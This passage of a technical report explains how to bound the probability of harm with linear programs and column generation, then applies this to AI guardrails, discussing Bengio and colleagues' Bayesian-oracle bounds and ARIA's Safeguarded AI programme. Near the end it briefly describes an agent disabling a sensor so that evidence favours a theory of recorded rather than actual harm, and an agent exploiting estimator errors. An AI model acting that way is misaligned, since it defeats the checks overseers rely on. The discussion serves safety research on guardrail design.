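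That special case doesn't explain everything, because the probabilistic problem can be hard even where plain satisfiability is easy, as Finger and De Bona point out in *A Logic Based Algorithm for Solving Probabilistic Satisfiability*. Suppose five machines stand in a ring and neighbours never run at the same time. Plain satisfiability is trivial, since switching every machine off satisfies every rule. Now suppose each machine is said to run 45% of the time. Two neighbours need only 90% of the time between them, so no pair of figures looks wrong. But at most two of the five machines can run at once, so the machines can run at most 40% of the time on average, and the figures are inconsistent.

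To see this, we had to find the largest set of machines that can run together. For an arbitrary network of conflicts between machines, the largest share of time that each machine can run is the reciprocal of the network's fractional chromatic number, which is NP-hard to compute. This is so even though each conflict rule involves only two machines, and plain satisfiability is always easy for sentences of that form.

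Because of this hardness, a claim that the probability of harm can't exceed 0.01 is harder to check than a claim that it could be 0.01. A distribution over $m+1$ worlds can prove that it could be 0.01. A certificate that it can't exceed 0.01 consists of $m$ multipliers, but it is valid only if an inequality holds in every world, and $10^{42}$ worlds are too many to check one by one.

### Adding worlds as they are needed

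*Column generation* solves the program over a short list of worlds and adds others only if they would raise the probability of harm. The name comes from the table of coefficients, in which each world is a column. To choose the next world, the method uses the multipliers from the short program. The *reduced cost* of a world is the amount by which it breaks the dual constraint:

$$r(\omega)=1_H(\omega)-a-\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(\omega).$$

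If no world has a positive reduced cost, the multipliers are a certificate for the full program, and the answer from the short list is exact. Otherwise, the method adds the world with the largest reduced cost and solves again.

The fictitious plant in the earlier example needed two of its three safeguards. Its engineers no longer assume that two working safeguards are enough, and they now also consider floods.

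| Sentence | Lowest probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| A works | 0.99 |
| B works | 0.99 |
| C works | 0.99 |
| There is no flood | 0.999 |
| If B and C work and there is no flood, there is no harm | 0.996 |
| If A and B work and there is no flood, there is no harm | 1 |
| If A and C work and there is no flood, there is no harm | 1 |

Five yes-or-no facts (three safeguards, flood and harm) give 32 worlds. The last two sentences are certain, so they rule out three of the worlds and need no multipliers. For each of the other five sentences, let $g_i$ be 1 when the sentence is false and 0 when it is true. The assessments cap the averages of the $g_i$ at 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.004.

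We start with the four worlds from the plant's earlier worst case. In one, nothing fails, and in each of the other three, two safeguards fail and harm follows. The program over these worlds gives 0.015, with a multiplier of 1/2 on each safeguard's sentence and 0 on the other two sentences.

In the first round, the search looks for the world with the largest reduced cost. Harm adds 1 to the reduced cost, each failed safeguard subtracts 1/2, and a flood adds nothing because its multiplier is 0. The best world is therefore one where a flood causes harm while all three safeguards work, with a reduced cost of 1. Adding this world raises the probability of harm to 0.016 and gives the flood sentence a multiplier of 1.

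In the second round, the penalty for a flood equals the value of harm. The best world is now one in which harm occurs although only A fails. In this world "A works" is false, with a penalty of 1/2, and so is the fifth sentence, whose penalty is still 0, so the world's reduced cost is 1/2. Adding this world raises the probability of harm to 0.018 and gives the fifth sentence a multiplier of 1/2.

A third search finds no world with a positive reduced cost, so 0.018 is the upper probability. The method used six of the 29 possible worlds. In the worst case, A and B fail with probability 0.003, A and C with 0.003, B and C with 0.007, A alone with 0.004, and a flood causes harm with probability 0.001.

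### The search as weighted satisfiability

In this example, we could find each new world by inspection. With hundreds of sentences, the search itself is a hard problem, but a familiar one. Give each sentence its multiplier as a weight and give "harm occurs" a weight of 1. Then

$$r(\omega)=\big(\text{total weight of the sentences true in }\omega\big)-\sum_i\lambda_i-a,$$

so the world with the largest reduced cost is the one whose true sentences weigh the most. This is the *weighted maximum-satisfiability problem* that Andersen and Pretolani (2001), in *Easy Cases of Probabilistic Satisfiability*, identify as the search step. In the second round, the weights were 1/2 for each safeguard, 1 for "no flood", 0 for the fifth sentence and 1 for harm. The multipliers add up to 2.5. The heaviest world has harm, no flood, and B and C working, with a weight of 3, so its reduced cost is 0.5. A ceiling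 on a sentence's probability is a floor on the probability of its negation, so it fits the same scheme.

Hansen and colleagues replace the logical connectives with arithmetic on variables that equal 0 or 1, so "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$ and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $x+y-xy$. The search then maximises an ordinary polynomial, which they say can be done by algebraic methods, cutting planes, branch-and-bound, or conversion to an integer program. They found that the final exact search takes less computation than one might expect, because most multipliers are 0 at the optimum, leaving few terms.

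### What a search that stops early can still prove

As with the tank's grid, the value computed from a short list can be too low but never too high. Someone who stopped at the first list would report 0.015 instead of 0.018.

The largest reduced cost repairs this. If no world breaks the dual constraint by more than $r$, raising the constant $a$ by $r$ satisfies the constraint in every world. The multipliers and the new constant are then a valid certificate, and if the list gives the value $v$,

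$$P(H)\ \le\ v+r.$$

If harm is rare, this bound is often useless until $r$ is almost 0, because $r$ may be far larger than the probability being bounded. Scaling the multipliers can give a much tighter bound. In the example, the constant is 0 and the weighted sum of the $g_i$ is never negative, so worlds without harm always pass the test. In harm worlds, the sum is at least $1-r$. If $r$ is below 1, dividing every multiplier by $1-r$ gives a certificate with the value $v/(1-r)$.

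| Worlds on the list | Value on the list | Largest reduced cost | Bound after adding it | Bound after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.015 | 1 | 1 (vacuous) | none |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.516 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

If the weighted sum plus the constant is negative in some world without harm, one has to raise the constant before scaling, as in the repair of the tank's grid.

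Both bounds require the true largest reduced cost, or a number proven to be at least as large. If the second search had missed the world in which only A fails and found nothing above 0, adding 0 to 0.016 would have given a false bound that appeared to be proven.

Hansen and colleagues recommend quick heuristics, such as tabu search, for most rounds, because any world with a positive reduced cost is worth adding. An exact algorithm must then run at least once to prove that none is left. A branch-and-bound solver that runs out of time still gives a proven upper limit on the largest reduced cost it could have found. With a limit of 0.01 in the last round, scaling would give a bound of 0.0182 and adding would give 0.028. The multipliers may contain rounding errors, as long as they are nonnegative and the search uses the same rounded values.

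### How large the problems can be

*Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* (Jaumard, Hansen and Poggi de Aragão, 1991) reports solving problems with up to 140 variables and 300 clauses (sentences of the form "this or that or that") in reasonable time. By 1999, Hansen and colleagues could solve problems with up to 500 unconditional sentences, and larger ones by decomposition.

They also handle comparisons that give no probability for either event, such as "a leak is less likely than a power cut". Problems with 100 variables, 200 sentences and 200 comparisons took about 1,000 seconds to solve.

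These are some of the published times, from very different machines:

| Work | Problem | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jaumard and colleagues | 200 sentences, 20 of them conditional | 30 minutes |
| Finger and De Bona | 50 probabilities and 400 certain clauses, consistent | 0.76 seconds |
| Finger and De Bona | 100 probabilities and 800 certain clauses, inconsistent | 29.4 seconds |
| Klinov and Parsia | 1,000 probabilistic statements added to a scientific vocabulary | 7 to 21 minutes |

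#### Where the hard cases lie

Random satisfiability problems with three variables per clause change abruptly from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable as the ratio of clauses to variables rises. Nearly all are satisfiable below a ratio of about 3, and nearly none are above 6. Solvers are fast in both ranges but take much longer in between, and longest near 4.3, where half the problems are satisfiable.

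Finger and De Bona looked for the same pattern in the probabilistic problem. Their first method translates the problem into one plain satisfiability problem and gives that to a standard solver. The pattern appeared with 40 variables and four probabilities, and the transition was at a ratio of about 4. With only six probabilities, the method was almost impractical near the transition, because the size of the translation grows roughly with the cube of the number of probabilities.

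The second method is a form of column generation that uses a satisfiability solver to produce each new world. With 150 variables, 12 probabilities and 200 random problems at each ratio, the transition was at a ratio of about 3.9. The fast times in the table come from problems well away from the transition, so they are weak evidence about the hardest cases.

Much of the gain came from treating sentences that are certain as limits on which worlds are possible, as in the plant example. An older formulation, which gave each of these sentences its own constraint, took far longer and showed no transition on the random problems that Finger and De Bona had used for the first method.

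These experiments test only consistency, but the same code can bound the probability of harm. One adds the assessment that harm has probability at least $t$ and tests again. If the list becomes inconsistent, the upper probability is below $t$. Ten tests, each halving the range, locate the upper probability to within 0.001.

#### A thousand statements

Klinov and Parsia, in *Implementing an Efficient SAT Solver for a Probabilistic Description Logic*, credit Hansen and Perron with solving problems of 800 to 1,000 formulas. Their own program, Pronto, works with ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of a field's concepts and the relations between them. Klinov and Parsia added random probabilistic statements to five real ontologies, including one of cell types and one of fish anatomy.

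An ontology's logic is too rich to turn into a short list of clauses, so Pronto uses an integer program for the search and a separate reasoner for the logic. The integer program finds the world with the largest reduced cost, and the reasoner checks whether that world is possible. If it is not, the reasoner finds a smallest set of facts that cannot all be true. Pronto then excludes that combination and solves the integer program again.

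With 1,000 statements over 500 concepts, there are up to $2^{500}$ worlds. Pronto generated an average of 395 to 449 of them, depending on the ontology. Run times grew faster than the number of statements. On an ontology of cell structures, the average time rose from 79 seconds with 250 statements to 1,276 seconds with 1,000.

These problems were all built to be consistent, which makes them harder on average for this method. For inconsistent problems, Klinov and Parsia watch for multipliers that stay positive over many rounds while the objective hardly changes. The statements with those multipliers are often the ones that conflict, so Pronto tests them separately. This proved inconsistency in more than 90% of the inconsistent problems.

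Starting from better bounds can also save time. *Merging the Local and Global Approaches to Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2004) combines column generation with rules that tighten the bounds on a few sentences at a time. For example, if A has probability at least 0.9 and "if A then B" at least 0.8, then B has probability at least 0.7. Each rule is a small dual certificate, so the method can justify its final bounds step by step. Combining the two also steadies column generation's multipliers, which otherwise tend to swing widely from one round to the next.

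### Treating the worlds themselves as unknowns

Since $m+1$ worlds are enough, a solver can also construct them. *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* (2015) does this with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. These unknowns encode which facts hold in each world, and the others are the worlds' probabilities. For 100 sentences about 140 facts, a direct version would have about 14,000 yes-or-no unknowns instead of $10^{42}$ probabilities, so it would fit in memory, though it would still be hard to solve.

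This form also allows assessments joined by "or", which no single linear program can express. In the paper's example, three friends each go to one of two bars tonight. Alice goes to her favourite with probability 6/7, Bob to his with 5/7 and Charlie to his with 4/7, but we don't know which bar each prefers. We do know that exactly two of them will be at the first bar, so their probabilities of being there must add up to 2. Only $6/7+5/7+3/7$ works, so Alice and Bob prefer the first bar and Charlie the second. With a few such assessments, one can solve an ordinary linear program for each combination of alternatives and take the highest bound on harm, but each added assessment doubles the number of combinations.

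### Splitting a problem into overlapping groups

The parts of a large system often affect each other through only a few facts. Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts describe a pipeline with 11 stations. Each station involves ten of these facts and shares one with the next station, such as whether the pipe between them is open. Each sentence, including the one about harm, concerns only one station.

Instead of one distribution over $2^{100}$ worlds, we can use a separate distribution for each station. Each has $2^{10}=1,024$ unknowns, or 11,264 in all, and ten extra constraints require neighbouring stations to agree on the probability of the fact they share. Any solution of this smaller program extends to the whole pipeline. For two stations with a shared fact $s$ and other facts $x$ and $y$, the distribution

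$$p(x,s,y)=\frac{p_1(x,s)\,p_2(s,y)}{p(s)}$$

agrees with both stations, and worlds in which $p(s)=0$ get probability 0. Adding the stations one at a time covers the rest, so the small program gives exactly the same bounds as the full one.

This formula makes the stations independent once the shared fact is known. Unlike independence between the steel plate's inputs, this independence does not lower the bound, because no assessment and no definition of harm involves $x$ and $y$ together. Douanya Nguetsé, Hansen and Jaumard reach the same conclusion in *Probabilistic satisfiability and decomposition*. They show that probabilistic satisfiability gives the same bounds as a model built on a network of such groups, which implies that it already takes some independence relations into account. They also apply column generation to the decomposed form, where the algorithm can exploit the fact that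 most coefficients are 0.

The saving depends on how the groups overlap. If two neighbouring stations shared eight facts instead of one, there would be 255 linking constraints between them. If harm depended on facts at both ends of the pipeline, every group in between would have to include those facts and would grow. Andersen and Pretolani describe the overlap with a graph that joins two variables whenever they appear in the same clause, and they give solution methods for tree-like graphs called partial $k$-trees. The ring of five machines is a partial 2-tree, so its probabilities are easy to check even though the general problem is hard. Another of their easy cases, in which a related diagram of the clauses has no cycles, can be solved in time proportional to the size of the problem.

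### Assessments that need no program

For some assessments, adding a few numbers replaces the linear program. In the blood-group example from the start of the report, the cheap test puts a mass of 5/8 on the set {A, B}, 1/8 on {AB} and 2/8 on {O}. The upper probability of an event is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. For "A or O" this is $5/8+2/8=7/8$, as before. The lower probability is the total mass of the sets contained in the event. Only {O} is contained in "A or O", so its lower probability is 2/8.

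Lower probabilities that come from such masses are called *completely monotone*. Quaeghebeur's *Completely monotone outer approximations of lower probabilities on finite possibility spaces* explains how to test for them. The test goes through the events from smallest to largest and gives each a mass equal to its lower probability minus the masses of all smaller events inside it. If no mass is negative, the lower probability is completely monotone, and the upper average of any quantity, such as a loss, can be computed without a linear program. It is the sum of each event's mass times the quantity's largest value on that event. For a wider class, called 2-monotone, the upper average can also be computed without a linear program, using an integral over the quantity's levels.

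If some masses are negative, Quaeghebeur replaces the lower probabilities with smaller ones that are completely monotone. This enlarges the credal set, so an upper bound on harm can rise but not fall. One of his examples has four worlds, where every pair has lower probability 1/3 and every set of three has 1/2. Each set of three would then have mass $1/2-3\times 1/3=-1/2$. His method reduces the lower probability of every pair to 1/6, which raises the upper probability of a harm event of two worlds from 2/3 to 5/6.

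This loses a lot of precision to avoid solving a program with four unknowns. The shortcut is more useful for bounding thousands of quantities from the same assessments. It doesn't help with hundreds of sentences, because it needs a lower probability for every event, and even 20 worlds give about a million events.

### Which solver to use

For programs small enough to write down, the choice of algorithm still affects the running time. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved Linear Programming Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss*, compared the simplex method, affine scaling and the primal-dual method for detecting sure loss. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, while the other two move through its interior.

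The comparison used problems with 2 to 256 assessments and 2 to 256 worlds, with results averaged over 1,000 random problems of each size. Half of the comparison used assessments that avoid sure loss. The other half used lists in which a single added assessment causes a contradiction, the hardest kind to detect.

There was no practical difference between the methods on small problems, but on large ones the improved primal-dual method was at least three times as fast as the others. Searching over distributions is faster when there are many more worlds than assessments, and searching over multipliers is faster when there are many more assessments than worlds.

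The simplex method does badly on the multiplier version because that version has only one corner, where every multiplier is 0, and the method can take many steps there without improving the objective. Interior methods can also stop early in a way the simplex method can't. The optimum is 0 if the assessments avoid sure loss, and otherwise the objective is unbounded below. Any feasible point with a negative value therefore proves sure loss, and the solver can stop at once. Finding a starting point usually requires solving a separate program, but Nakharutai and colleagues found formulas that give one directly.

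These results carry over only partly to column generation. The largest test problems had 256 worlds, all written out in full, and the simplex code was a teaching implementation, not a commercial solver. Column generation solves a sequence of nearly identical programs, and the simplex method can restart from the previous corner each time a world is added, which is difficult to do with interior methods. For hundreds of sentences, most of the difficulty is in searching for the next world to add, and a faster linear programming solver does not speed up that search.

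## A guardrail for an AI agent that weighs several theories of the world

In the earlier cases, people assessed separate facts about one system, such as a failure rate or an average. For an AI agent in a complicated environment, the evidence may instead fit several complete descriptions of that environment, and these may imply different levels of danger for the agent's next action. A *guardrail*, a check that can block an action before the agent takes it, has to use these differing descriptions to make one decision.

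### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee depends on three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

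They argue that testing alone can't support such a guarantee. Their simplest example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Concluding that it probably fails less than once in a million miles is generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would cover the distance without a failure 37% of the time. Their own objection is that the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

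The formal definition allows credal sets. Given a state of the world and an action, the world model returns a set of one or more probability distributions over what happens next. One reason to allow several is that nobody can model human behaviour both accurately and readably. The model can instead list the ways a person might behave, and the verifier must then check every one. If the specification limits the probability of harm, a verifier that covers the whole set is bounding the upper probability of harm.

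Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. The operator's certificate from the start of the report, with one multiplier and three worlds, is at level 10. A certificate over $10^{42}$ worlds reaches level 9 at best, because only a machine can check it.

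The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. These replies are sound, but a model with enough uncertainty gives a vacuous bound. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because people might not be able to audit the AI's model, and an AI can do damage by accident without an accurate model. Small errors also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, their formula guarantees only a probability of $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, that a thousand-step specification is met.

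### Three theories about a valve

In a fictitious chemical plant, an AI agent proposes to open a valve. The plant's records fit three theories about the pipe behind it. The probability that opening the valve causes harm is 0.001 if the pipe is empty, 0.02 if it contains some residue, and 0.6 if it is under pressure. Each theory is a complete probability distribution over worlds, whereas an assessment bounds only one average.

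If no one specifies how plausible each theory is, the credal set contains every mixture of the three. A mixture's probability of harm is a weighted average of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.6, so it is at most 0.6, and it equals 0.6 when the pressure theory has all the weight. The upper probability of harm is therefore the largest of the three probabilities. Its certificate is the constant 0.6 with no multipliers.

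If the engineers can say something about the weights, the bound becomes a linear program over them. Write $h_k$ for the probability of harm under theory $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight:

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_k w_k h_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k w_k\,g_{ik}\le b_i,\quad \sum_k w_k=1,\quad w_k\ge 0.$$

This is the primal program with theories in place of worlds. Each assessment $i$ caps a weighted sum of the weights, with coefficients $g_{ik}$. Suppose the engineers put the weight of the residue theory at no more than 0.2 and that of the pressure theory at no more than 0.01. The worst case uses both allowances in full:

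$$0.01\times 0.6+0.2\times 0.02+0.79\times 0.001=0.01079.$$

The certificate has a constant of 0.001 and multipliers of 0.019 on the residue ceiling and 0.599 on the pressure ceiling. Halving the pressure ceiling would lower the bound to 0.0078, while halving the much larger residue ceiling would lower it only to 0.0089.

The engineers can also give comparisons. If they say only that pressure is at most a tenth as likely as residue, the bound is 0.073, reached with weights of 10/11 on residue and 1/11 on pressure.

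The pipe is either under pressure or not, and the maximum, 0.6, is the chance of harm if it is, whatever weight the engineers gave that theory. The smaller figure, 0.01079, is an upper bound on the chance of harm averaged over the engineers' uncertainty. The bound is useful to someone who approves many such actions and whose weights are right on the whole. A guardrail that blocks actions above 0.05 would stop the agent if it used the maximum and let it proceed if it used the smaller figure.

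### The cautious but plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound on harm under the true theory that is less pessimistic than the maximum over the whole list. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence published the paper in 2025. They start with a *prior*, a weight for each theory before any data, and let observations $D$ change it into a *posterior*:

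$$P(\tau\mid D)\ \propto\ P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D).$$

A theory $\tau$ gains weight if the observations were likely under it. A guardrail could use these weights to average the theories' probabilities of harm, but a correct theory with a small weight would then have little influence. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee vote on whether an action is dangerous, where the only member with the right theory is in the minority.

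Their first bound is for independent observations from an unchanging source. It uses the probability of harm under $\tilde\tau$, the theory for which the posterior times the probability of harm is largest. If the posterior weights for the valve are 0.79 (empty), 0.2 (residue) and 0.01 (pressure), the products are 0.00079, 0.004 and 0.006, so $\tilde\tau$ is the pressure theory and the guardrail uses 0.6. If the weight of the pressure theory falls below 0.0067, $\tilde\tau$ becomes the residue theory and the guardrail uses 0.02.

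The guarantee is that, after enough data, the probability of harm under the true theory $\tau^*$ is no higher than under $\tilde\tau$. With independent data, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1, as long as its prior was positive and no two theories on the list are identical. Once it has the largest posterior,

$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*),$$

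and dividing by $P(\tau^*\mid D)$ gives the result.

The theorem's weakness is that it applies only "after enough data" without specifying how much, and the guardrail can't detect when it has enough. Bengio and colleagues do give the average speed at which evidence accumulates. If the residue theory is true but starts with a weight of 0.2 against 0.79 for the empty pipe, the expected log odds favour it only after the valve has been opened 34 times.

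### When the agent's own actions shape the data

An agent that learns as it acts changes what it will observe next, so its data are not independent. The true theory may then never dominate the others. For example, if two theories differ only about the first observation, no later evidence can separate them.

Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't require independence. For any small $\delta$, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the posterior of the true theory always stays above $\delta$ times its prior. The proof shows that 1 divided by this posterior never rises in expectation, then applies Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality from a single moment to a whole sequence.

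It follows that the probability of harm under the true theory is at most the largest product of a theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. For the valve, the largest product is 0.006. With $\delta=0.05$ and a prior of 0.01, the bound is 0.006/0.0005 = 12, which is vacuous because a probability never exceeds 1.

Their stronger bound is the largest probability of harm under any theory in a *credible set*. Theories are ranked by posterior, and the set includes each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, the set contains the true theory at every moment with probability at least $1-\delta$.

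We don't know which theory is true, so we don't know its prior, but on a finite list we can use the smallest prior. For the valve, the smallest prior is 0.01, so $\delta=0.05$ requires an $\alpha$ below 0.0005, say 0.0004. All three theories start in the set. Suppose engineers evacuate the site and open the valve four times by remote control without incident. Under the pressure theory, this had a probability of $0.4^4$, or 2.6%, so the theory's posterior falls to 0.00026 and it drops out of the set.

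The linear program can use the same evidence. If theory $k$ gave the evidence probability $L_k$, the largest probability of harm afterwards is the maximum of

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k L_k h_k}{\sum_k w_k L_k}$$

over the prior weights that the assessments allow. This is a ratio of the kind that the conditional questions about the football tournament produced, and the same rescaling turns it into a single linear program.

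| Bound | Before the trials | After four harmless openings | What it limits if one of the three theories is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program over weights | 0.0108 | 0.0048 | Harm averaged over the theories |
| Cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ | 0.6 | 0.02 | Harm under the true theory, after an unknown amount of data |
| Credible set | 0.6 | 0.02 | Harm under the true theory, except with probability 5% |
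| Largest on the list | 0.6 | 0.6 | Harm under the true theory |

The credible-set bound is also natural extension, since it is the upper probability over all mixtures of the theories in the set. Evidence affects this bound only by removing theories from the set. The program over weights keeps the pressure theory but limits its influence, so the program's bound changes smoothly where the credible-set bound jumps from 0.6 to 0.02.

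The example also shows why such guardrails can get stuck. A threshold of 0.05 would have stopped the agent from ever opening the valve, so the agent could never have gathered this evidence itself.

### An experiment with exploding rewards

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game small enough for exact calculation. The agent has ten actions and plays up to 25 rounds. It knows which of ten yes-or-no features each action has, but not which features are rewarded. The reward for an action is the number of rewarded features it has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the $2^{10}=1,024$ possible sets of rewarded features is a theory, and all start with the same prior.

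If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. The threshold is roughly the best action's average reward, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. An action whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time, while one whose average reward is 1 lower does so 16% of the time.

Each guardrail blocks actions whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a cutoff $C$, and the game ends if it blocks all ten. The comparison covers 10,000 games and includes guardrails based on the cautious theory, the credible set, the plain posterior average, and the true probability, which a guardrail wouldn't have in practice.

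The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions at small cutoffs but many at $C=0.1$. That is expected, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time. The cutoff applies to each action, and the risk adds up over the game. The total risk is at most $25C$, by the same sum rule as for the plant in which any failure causes harm, so limiting it to 5% takes a cutoff of 0.002.

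The plain-average guardrail had no explosions at small cutoffs and frequent ones at larger cutoffs. With $\alpha$ near 0, the credible-set guardrail blocked almost everything, so it had few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked very little and the games often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious-theory guardrail was about as restrictive as the credible set with a small $\alpha$, although its assumption of independent data doesn't hold in this game.

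They also checked how often the credible-set bound was at least as high as the true probability. This happened more often than the theorem guarantees, but the guarantee is only $1-1024\,\alpha$, which is 0 or less once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001. For large $\alpha$, the good success rate came from the less dangerous actions. The bound was usually too low where a guardrail matters most, when the true probability of harm was 0.5.

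The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious guardrails beat the plain average. Its conditions were also favourable, since the true theory was always on the list and the agent computed the posterior exactly.

### If the true theory is missing from the list

Suppose the pipe behind the valve contains a corrosive gas, opening the valve causes harm with probability 0.9, and no theory on the list describes this. Then neither 0.6 nor 0.01079 guarantees anything about the true risk, and more data won't necessarily help. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data the posterior settles on the listed theories whose overall predictions are closest to the truth. Those theories can still be wrong about harm, even if they predict nearly everything else well.

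If two theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. They give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two biased coins. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 90%, the other gives it 10%, and heads is the harmful outcome. Whenever tails lead heads by four, the posterior of the 90% theory is 0.00015, and a credible set with $\alpha=0.0004$ contains only the 10% theory. The bound on harm is then 0.1, while the true probability is 0.5. With a fair coin, tails lead by four infinitely often.

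The maximum over the whole list, 0.9, does better in this example. It is a valid bound for the next toss even though neither theory is true, because a fair coin is an equal mixture of the two. For the valve, 0.6 remains a valid bound if the truth is some mixture of the three listed theories.

To allow for a truth that no mixture covers, one can add a fourth entry, "none of these", with a probability of harm of 1. The maximum then becomes 1, which is uninformative. The program over weights also gives 1 unless someone caps the new entry's weight. With a cap of 0.005, adding the entry raises the bound from 0.01079 to 0.015785. The cap is a judgement about the quality of the list, and none of the listed theories can provide evidence for it.

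Bengio and colleagues discuss an omission that the agent itself might cause. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the instruments record harm. The two agree as long as the instruments work, so the evidence can't distinguish them. If the agent disables a sensor, later evidence will favour the second theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering as harm, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt while both theories are still in the credible set.

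Even with a complete list, a real system would have to estimate the posterior and search for the most pessimistic credible theory before every action. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the true posterior, so safety could improve as AI grows more powerful. More computing power would reduce estimation errors but would not supply a missing theory. A search that overlooks the most pessimistic credible theory returns too low a maximum, as column generation does when it stops early. Bengio also asks how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit errors in the estimator.

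Another open problem is that a complete theory of the world is too large to handle, so Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations. Natural extension is one way to get them. If a theory consists of a few assessments, its upper probability of harm can replace $h_k$ in the program over weights, and the bound is still valid.

### What ARIA's programme asks for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is pursuing related ideas in a £59 million programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI that must prove that another AI system meets its specification. The main example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences.

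One version of the guardrail limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. As in the clinical trials, nobody can observe both outcomes. The gatekeeper takes them from the world model, so the bound depends on parts of the model that we can't check directly by observation.

The plan accepts sound bounds, and it also accepts estimates that converge on the right answer if they include an adversarial search for the worst case. Proofs should come with certificates that a simple program can check. Dalrymple lists several kinds, including barrier certificates, which show that a system never enters an unsafe region. He doesn't list multipliers from a linear program, but a simple program can check those too when the list of worlds is short.

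The bound of Bengio and colleagues is a maximum over theories and doesn't use a linear program. The sum of doubts that Barrett and colleagues calculated for part of a frontier AI safety case is the optimal value of a linear program with seven illustrative assessments, though the result was vacuous.

The programme has changed a great deal since 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the programme's mathematical tools instead.

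Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and aims to make society more resilient. The plan still gives upper bounds on harm as an example of what a specification should express. It also calls for the tools to handle both ordinary probability and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, and it names imprecise probabilistic models as a target.

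The first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a call for teams to build, verify or attack security-critical components was open until 1 July 2026, and ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids. The tools are fully funded, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann still hopes to apply the tools to energy, transport and medical devices as they mature. Bounds like these matter most there, because a proof about software can cover every input, but a proof about a power grid also depends on a model of the weather and the grid's users.

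## When an assessment is wrong or left out

If the true theory is missing from a guardrail's list, the bound on harm can be too low, and more data may never reveal it. Other mistakes in a world model are less serious. The three-world example from the start of the report is small enough to measure the effect of each mistake. Its worlds are no incident, a minor incident and harm, with recorded losses of 0, 1 and 10. The operator has assessed that the average loss is at most 0.05 and that an incident has probability at least 0.02. These assessments give an upper probability of harm of 0.03/9, or about 0.0033.

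### Leaving out a true assessment

Suppose the operator forgets the assessment about incidents. Every distribution that satisfies both assessments also satisfies the one about loss, so the credal set for both lies inside the credal set for the loss assessment alone. The largest probability of harm in the smaller set cannot exceed the largest in the set that contains it. Leaving out an assessment can therefore raise the upper probability or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The dual program gives the same result, because any certificate for the shorter list of assessments is still valid for the longer list if the added assessment gets a multiplier of 0.

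Leaving out the incident floor raises the bound from 0.0033 to 0.005. The looser bound is still valid, because a true distribution that satisfies both assessments also satisfies the one that remains. For the same reason, splitting patients into groups never widened the range of harm, and engineers can drop the assumption that a projectile's speed and a plate's thickness are independent and still have a valid bound.

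All this assumes that the remaining assessments are true, and the omitted one may have been the only evidence that they are not. If incidents really have probability 0.06, an operator who enters that floor along with the loss ceiling finds sure loss, as before, and knows that something is wrong. If the operator leaves out the incident rate, the calculation gives a bound of 0.005 with no sign of the error.

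Adding an assessment, even an alarming one, never raises the upper probability. At the plant with the monitor, the upper probability of harm fell when a second team reported that unmonitored runs were more dangerous than the first team had thought. Adding a false assessment is a worse mistake than leaving out a true one, because it can make the upper probability too low.

### Choosing the next question

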